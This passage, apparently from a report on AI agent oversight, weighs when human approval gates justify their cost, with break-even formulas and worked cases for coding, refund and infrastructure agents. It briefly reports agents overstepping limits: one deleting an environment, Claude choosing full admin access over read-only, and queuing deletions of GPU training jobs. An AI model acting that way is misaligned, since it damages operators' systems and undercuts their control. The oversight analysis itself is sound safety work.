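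The team then has to sort the entries by cause, because the total doesn't show what needs repair. Suppose that in 18 of the 45 assisted successes from the first example, the person clarified a vague request, in 12 they supplied information the agent couldn't look up, in 9 they blocked an action that went beyond the task, and in 6 they overruled a plainly bad decision. Only the last 27 clearly call for repairs to the system. The 12 information gaps call for documentation or a new tool, the 9 blocked actions for narrower permissions, and the 6 bad decisions for an extra check or a different model.

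An entry should be able to list several causes. An entry for the Kiro outage could record that the agent chose to delete the environment, that its permissions allowed this, and that nobody else had to approve it. Engineers could then search for every case where an agent chose to delete something, including those where the permissions were also at fault. The team that built the agent shouldn't be the only one to classify its failures, because some of the possible causes would embarrass that team.

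Finally, the entry has to reach someone who can change the instructions, permissions or harness, as it does in the repair cycle Lopopolo's team uses. The last step of that cycle is to rerun the affected tasks without help. This is a better test of the change than a drop in corrections, since people may have stopped bothering to make them.

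## Where human intervention is worth its cost

An approval gate stops the agent until somebody answers, so even a perfect reviewer slows the work. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how often the gate prevents harm and how bad that harm would have been.

### What waiting costs

Suppose an agent has 480 minutes of work and pauses for approval 12 times. If a person takes 15 minutes to notice and answer each prompt, the waits add 180 minutes and the run takes 660. Each answer may take the person only ten seconds, so nearly all of the delay comes from waiting for them to notice the prompt.

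Approval gates delay an agent much longer overnight, when nobody is awake to respond. An engineer at Nuro told Anthropic that one of his overnight agents worked from 10 p.m. until 5 a.m. With a prompt every 40 minutes, it would have stopped at 10:40 p.m. and waited for him to wake up. A harness can avoid the wait by refusing automatically. Claude Code has a mode that denies any action that would otherwise trigger a prompt, and the agent continues with whatever work doesn't require that action. This works if the task has several independent parts, but not if everything depends on the refused step.

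A three-hour delay on Tuesday does little harm if nobody needs the result until Thursday, and a person with four agents can attend to the others during the wait. But requests from many agents can form a queue. A reviewer who needs two minutes per request can answer 30 an hour. If the agents send 40 an hour, 80 requests will be waiting at the end of an eight-hour day.

Few measurements of the delay exist. Osmani (2026), in *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates*, describes an automated coding system he built and tried on a film app. A search feature with no rejections took 7 minutes, while a favourites feature with two rejections and a human decision took 56. The rejections meant extra work for the agent, so the 49-minute gap isn't all waiting. The features may also have differed in difficulty. Osmani suggests timing each stage separately.

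Anthropic claims that among Team and Enterprise customers who have adopted auto mode, the people who use it ship about 25% more pull requests. Removing waits could produce a gain of that size if agents had previously spent a fifth of their time waiting. But Anthropic didn't assign users to auto mode at random, and the people who produce the most code also have the most reason to switch. The number of pull requests also doesn't measure the quality of the extra changes.

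### When a gate pays for itself

A gate pays when the loss it prevents, on average, is greater than the cost of review:

*p* × *k* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that an action is harmful, *k* is the catch rate, *L* is the loss if the action goes ahead, and *c* is the cost of reviewing it. The table shows how large the loss must be for the gate to pay for itself if a review takes 30 seconds of a programmer's time at $60 an hour, or $0.50, and one action in 1,000 is harmful. The first and last catch rates come from Anthropic's planted-command test, and the 80% rate is assumed.

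| Reviewer | Harmful actions that only the person stops | Loss must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone, as in Anthropic's test | 13.6% | about $3,700 |
| More reliable person alone | 80% | $625 |
| Person behind an automated check | 0.57% (6 in 1,053) | about $88,000 |

In the last row, a person would have to review about 175,000 actions to stop one harmful action that the check allowed. At 30 seconds each, that is roughly 37 weeks of full-time work.

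All three thresholds fall as harmful actions become more common, to about $184, $31 and $4,400 if one action in 50 is harmful. A gate on a few risky kinds of action can therefore be worth its cost even when a gate on every action isn't.

The rule leaves out the cost of needless refusals and waiting. If the reviewer refuses 1% of harmless actions and each refusal wastes $10 of work, a review costs about $0.60 and the thresholds rise by a fifth. If the delay from each prompt also costs $2, a review costs $2.60 and the thresholds are more than five times those in the table.

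*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for software that reads financial documents. Review is worth its cost when *q* is less than 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*, where *q* is the chance that the software reads a field correctly, *r* is the chance that the field is wrong after review, *c* is the cost of a review and *L* is the cost of a mistake. Suppose a review costs $1 and leaves 2% of fields wrong. If a mistake costs $100, a person should check any field whose chance of being right is below 97%. If a mistake costs $10, the cut-off is 88%. The confidence threshold should therefore vary with the cost of a mistake in each field. The two rules agree if *r* counts only the errors that the reviewer misses, but *r* can also include mistakes that the reviewer introduces.

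Neither rule accounts for one unreviewed mistake leading to another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a simple model in which the expected harm from each unreviewed action rises as the agent does more without review. In its example, the harm per action starts at a third of the cost of review. If errors didn't spread, reviewing nothing would minimize the combined cost of harm and review, but at the assumed rate of spread, the best choice is to review about a fifth of actions. The paper presents this as a conceptual model, not an estimate. The model assumes that review removes all the harm. It also treats actions as interchangeable, so it can't show which fifth to review. It makes sense to choose the decisions that the most later work depends on.

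### A procedure for placing people in a run

An organisation can reduce the chance of harm or the size of the loss before it asks anyone to review the agent's actions. Most of that work is done once, whereas a review step takes someone's time whenever it is triggered.

The team starts by listing the kinds of action the agent can take. The list should come from the agent's tools and credentials, because an agent with a database password can delete a table even if no one plans to ask it to. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) suggests three questions that suit this list: how quickly people would know the agent was wrong, how cleanly they could undo its work, and what would prove it right.

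Next, the team removes permissions that the task never needs, which brings the chance of the actions they allow close to zero. Agents don't always choose narrow permissions. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. The automated check caught the mismatch.

The team then makes the remaining actions reversible where it can, for example with snapshots, drafts, or a delay before a deletion takes effect. Under the table's assumptions, if recovering from a mistaken deletion costs $20,000, review by a person working alone is justified, even at the lower catch rate. If the harness keeps deleted files for 30 days and restoring them costs $200, none of the three reviewers is worth the cost.

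The remaining approval gates belong at plans, where one decision covers many actions; at releases, the last point before other people rely on the work; and at irreversible actions. Each approval prompt should make checking easy. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that skimming can be rational when the consequences of a missed defect seem remote. It describes research in which people engaged more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious.

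Before the team adopts mid-run correction, it needs to run a pilot that compares assisted and unassisted runs of the same tasks. A pilot of about 50 tasks can reveal serious damage, but not a difference of a few points.

The team also has to measure its reviewers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends putting invented failures, known bad outputs and replays of near misses into the approval stream. For a replay, someone first works out the right answer without time pressure, and the team compares it with what reviewers decide under their normal workload. Thirty planted cases give only a rough catch rate, since 15 catches would be consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 33% to 67%. That may still be enough to show whether a gate is close to breaking even. The framework also recommends a maximum load for each reviewer, because a catch rate measured on a quiet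 day won't hold when the queue is long.

Once the system is running, the team classifies every intervention by cause. Osmani reports that Vercel marks each agent run as "success", "flawed", "blocked" or "manual", and releases only the successes. A flawed run did the wrong thing, a blocked run lacked something it needed, such as a credential, and a manual run reached a step the agent is not yet allowed to take. Of these three, only a manual run shows a gate working as intended. Flawed and blocked runs may have causes that the team should repair if they recur often enough to justify the time.

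Each approval gate needs a review date, perhaps three months away, or sooner if the model or its tools change. Suppose a gate's reviewers have refused nothing in 2,000 prompts. The team can consider removing the gate if the reviewers catch most of the bad actions planted to test them. If they miss most of these, the team should change the prompt, the reviewers or the agent's access.

### A coding agent in an isolated copy

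An agent that works on a copy of a project can do little lasting damage there. Codex's cloud version, for example, runs in containers that OpenAI manages, with no access to the user's computer or unrelated data. The team should keep production passwords and customer data out of the copy, because deleting the container doesn't undo a leak.

Suppose the worst likely result of an action inside the copy is $20 of lost work. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and a reviewer catches 80% of those, each review prevents less than two cents of loss on average. That is far less than the $0.50 a review costs, so actions inside the copy don't need a gate.

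Having a person approve the plan before the agent acts on it can still be worth the cost, because a wrong plan may waste the whole run. If one plan in five is badly wrong, a reviewer notices half of those, and a wasted run costs $40, then reviewing the plan saves $4 per run on average. Two minutes of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour costs $2. Requiring approval only for long tasks would make the review more worthwhile.

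The other human decision comes when the code leaves the copy. The agent can submit a pull request and move on to something else, so review before merging doesn't delay it. If opening the pull request would itself expose something private, teams can use Anthropic's option to require a person's approval for pushes and pull requests while other actions run without prompts. The copy is also the easiest place to try mid-run correction, because the team can restore it.

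### An agent that issues refunds

A refund agent reads messages from strangers, some of whom want money they aren't owed. It needs to look up orders and issue refunds, but not to change bank details or pay out more than the customer spent. The payment software can enforce both limits by returning money only to the original card and capping the amount. Holding refunds for a day also gives staff time to cancel suspicious ones.

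If 2% of refunds are wrong, a reviewer catches 60% of those, and a two-minute review costs $1, then review saves more than it costs on refunds above about $83. A $40 refund can go through without review, but a $400 one should wait for a person.

A limit on single refunds doesn't protect against a mistake repeated across many refunds. If the agent misreads a policy and wrongly pays 1,000 customers $50 each, the company loses $50,000 without any of the refunds triggering a request for human approval. The company also needs limits on the daily total and on repeated refunds to one customer, and a person should decide whether to raise either limit.

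This gate also misses refunds that the agent wrongly denies. The company may even profit from these denials, so it won't notice the problem from its own accounts. Staff should read a random sample of denials, and customers need a way to reach a person.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies in four other countries, describes how an attack could reach such a system. An organisation lets a support agent use an outside scheduling tool and checks its permissions only at start-up. An attacker compromises the tool, calls account functions that should have required a fresh check each time, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. A person approving large refunds might notice a suspicious payment, but checking authority for every request and keeping the refund agent separate from other systems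 is better protection.

### An agent that changes production infrastructure

Human intervention is worthwhile where one bad action can shut down a service that thousands of people use. Anthropic's incident log includes a case in which a model attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure or contents) on a live database. In another incident Anthropic describes, Claude queued commands that would have deleted training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs, but an automated check flagged them before they ran.

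The agent can read logs and propose changes without human approval, as long as the logs contain no secrets. It should have no standing permission to delete databases or backups. The team can make many other changes recoverable by testing them on a copy and releasing them to a small share of users first. That leaves the decision to apply the change to the live system for a person to approve.

If one change in 200 would cause a $100,000 outage, and a careful review costs $25 (25 minutes at $60 an hour), the review pays for itself when the reviewer stops more than 5% of all harmful changes, not counting those that other safeguards would stop. Anthropic's testers would have stopped only an additional 0.57% behind the automated check, so a review as careless as theirs wouldn't be worth $25. A reviewer who spends 25 minutes with a list of everything the change will create, alter or delete should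 do much better, which can be tested by planting harmful changes.

Some actions can't wait 25 minutes for approval. During an outage, delay causes losses, so the team can approve a few reversible responses in advance, such as restarting a service or returning to the previous version. Any other action goes to whoever is on call.

An engineer at the payroll company Gusto told Anthropic that he turns off auto mode when working on production infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. He weighs the time saved against what the agent might get wrong "and how catastrophic that would be." His reasoning matches the break-even rule, but checking every call is probably excessive, since reading a log seldom needs as much scrutiny as deleting a server.

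### How published frameworks compare

Scales of autonomy are much older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment by remote control. For AI agents, it adopts the five levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who directs the work. At the next three, the user is first a collaborator who shares the work, then a consultant who advises while the agent leads, then an approver who steps in for specified risks and problems the agent can't resolve. At the highest level, the user is an observer whose only control is an emergency off-switch.

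Assigning a level to each kind of action is more useful than assigning one to each of the three cases, because the user's role can change within a case. The coding agent's user is a consultant when the plan is ready and little more than an observer until the pull request arrives. The refund agent's user is an approver for a $400 refund and an observer for a $40 one. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) takes this approach to software security, setting a maximum level for each class of action in each phase of a system's life. It also doesn't count an operator who can't meet its conditions for effective oversight.

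Feng and colleagues do agree with the result for the isolated copy. They think the risks of the observer level may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but that careful development may be justified in a closed environment where the agent can't affect the outside world. They also propose finding an agent's level by testing it alone, then adding human involvement step by step until the agent reaches a target success rate. This would show how much help the agent needs, but it could mislead if help sometimes spoils good runs. A team should record the success rate at every step so that it can see any falls.

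Osmani's version has six levels, and a task's risk and reversibility limit how much autonomy the agent can have. He argues that an agent can have more autonomy when rewriting a payment system with strong tests and a clean rollback than when automating documentation that nobody can check against a reliable source. The rule leads to the same conclusion if the tests reduce the chance of harm and the rollback reduces the loss enough to offset the higher stakes.

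Developers' current advice largely agrees with the procedure. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes letting the company's coding agent do low-risk work freely inside a bounded environment and stopping riskier actions for review, including requests to unfamiliar websites. Anthropic's check blocks production deployments, database migrations and mass deletions by default, and the company advises against replacing review of sensitive operations with auto mode. Neither company gives a minimum catch rate for human reviewers. Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, comes closer because it recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and regular audits of whether that oversight still works.

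The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are more cautious. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out the infrastructure agent and probably the refund agent. But they also recommend human approval for high-stakes actions, so they seem to expect some organisations to use agents for riskier tasks. Their advice to expand an agent's access gradually, and withdraw it after failures, would suit either case. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive, low-value process is needed at all, which organisations should do before making any decision about gates.

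### Where the break-even rule fails

The rule is least reliable for rare catastrophes because nobody can measure their probability well enough. If an agent has taken 10,000 actions without a disaster, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. For a $10 million loss, the expected harm per action could be anything from almost nothing to $3,000, so the rule could justify no review or several days of review for each action. Expected harm is also a poor guide for a company that the first disaster would bankrupt.

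When an action could cause irreversible harm, preventing it is better than relying on a reviewer. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models three kinds of protection and concludes that review and reversibility can't substitute for prevention when harm is irreversible. For reversibility, this is true almost by definition. Review can stop some irreversible actions, but the ones it misses still cause the full loss. If the agent must keep the ability to take such actions, the organisation needs several protections that are unlikely to fail together, and a favourable cost calculation shouldn't be enough to justify removing the human gate.

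A company that counts only its own losses will review too little when an agent's mistakes could also harm third parties. A data leak, for example, might cost the company $5,000 and its customers a total of $500,000. The company should count everyone's losses, but even then it may not be entitled to impose the risk on people who never agreed to it. Some Claude Code users already apply a stricter standard when other people are involved. A manager at the health company Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve messages or emails to other people, and the engineer at Nuro reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out.

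Legal duties apply whatever the calculation shows. If the law requires two people to confirm a biometric match, a company must keep the second person even if they rarely catch anything. Anthropic makes a related exception for organisations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Their Claude Code sessions start with manual approval unless someone chooses otherwise. The calculation can still help a company decide how much review to add beyond the legal minimum, and planted cases can show whether the required reviewers are catching anything.
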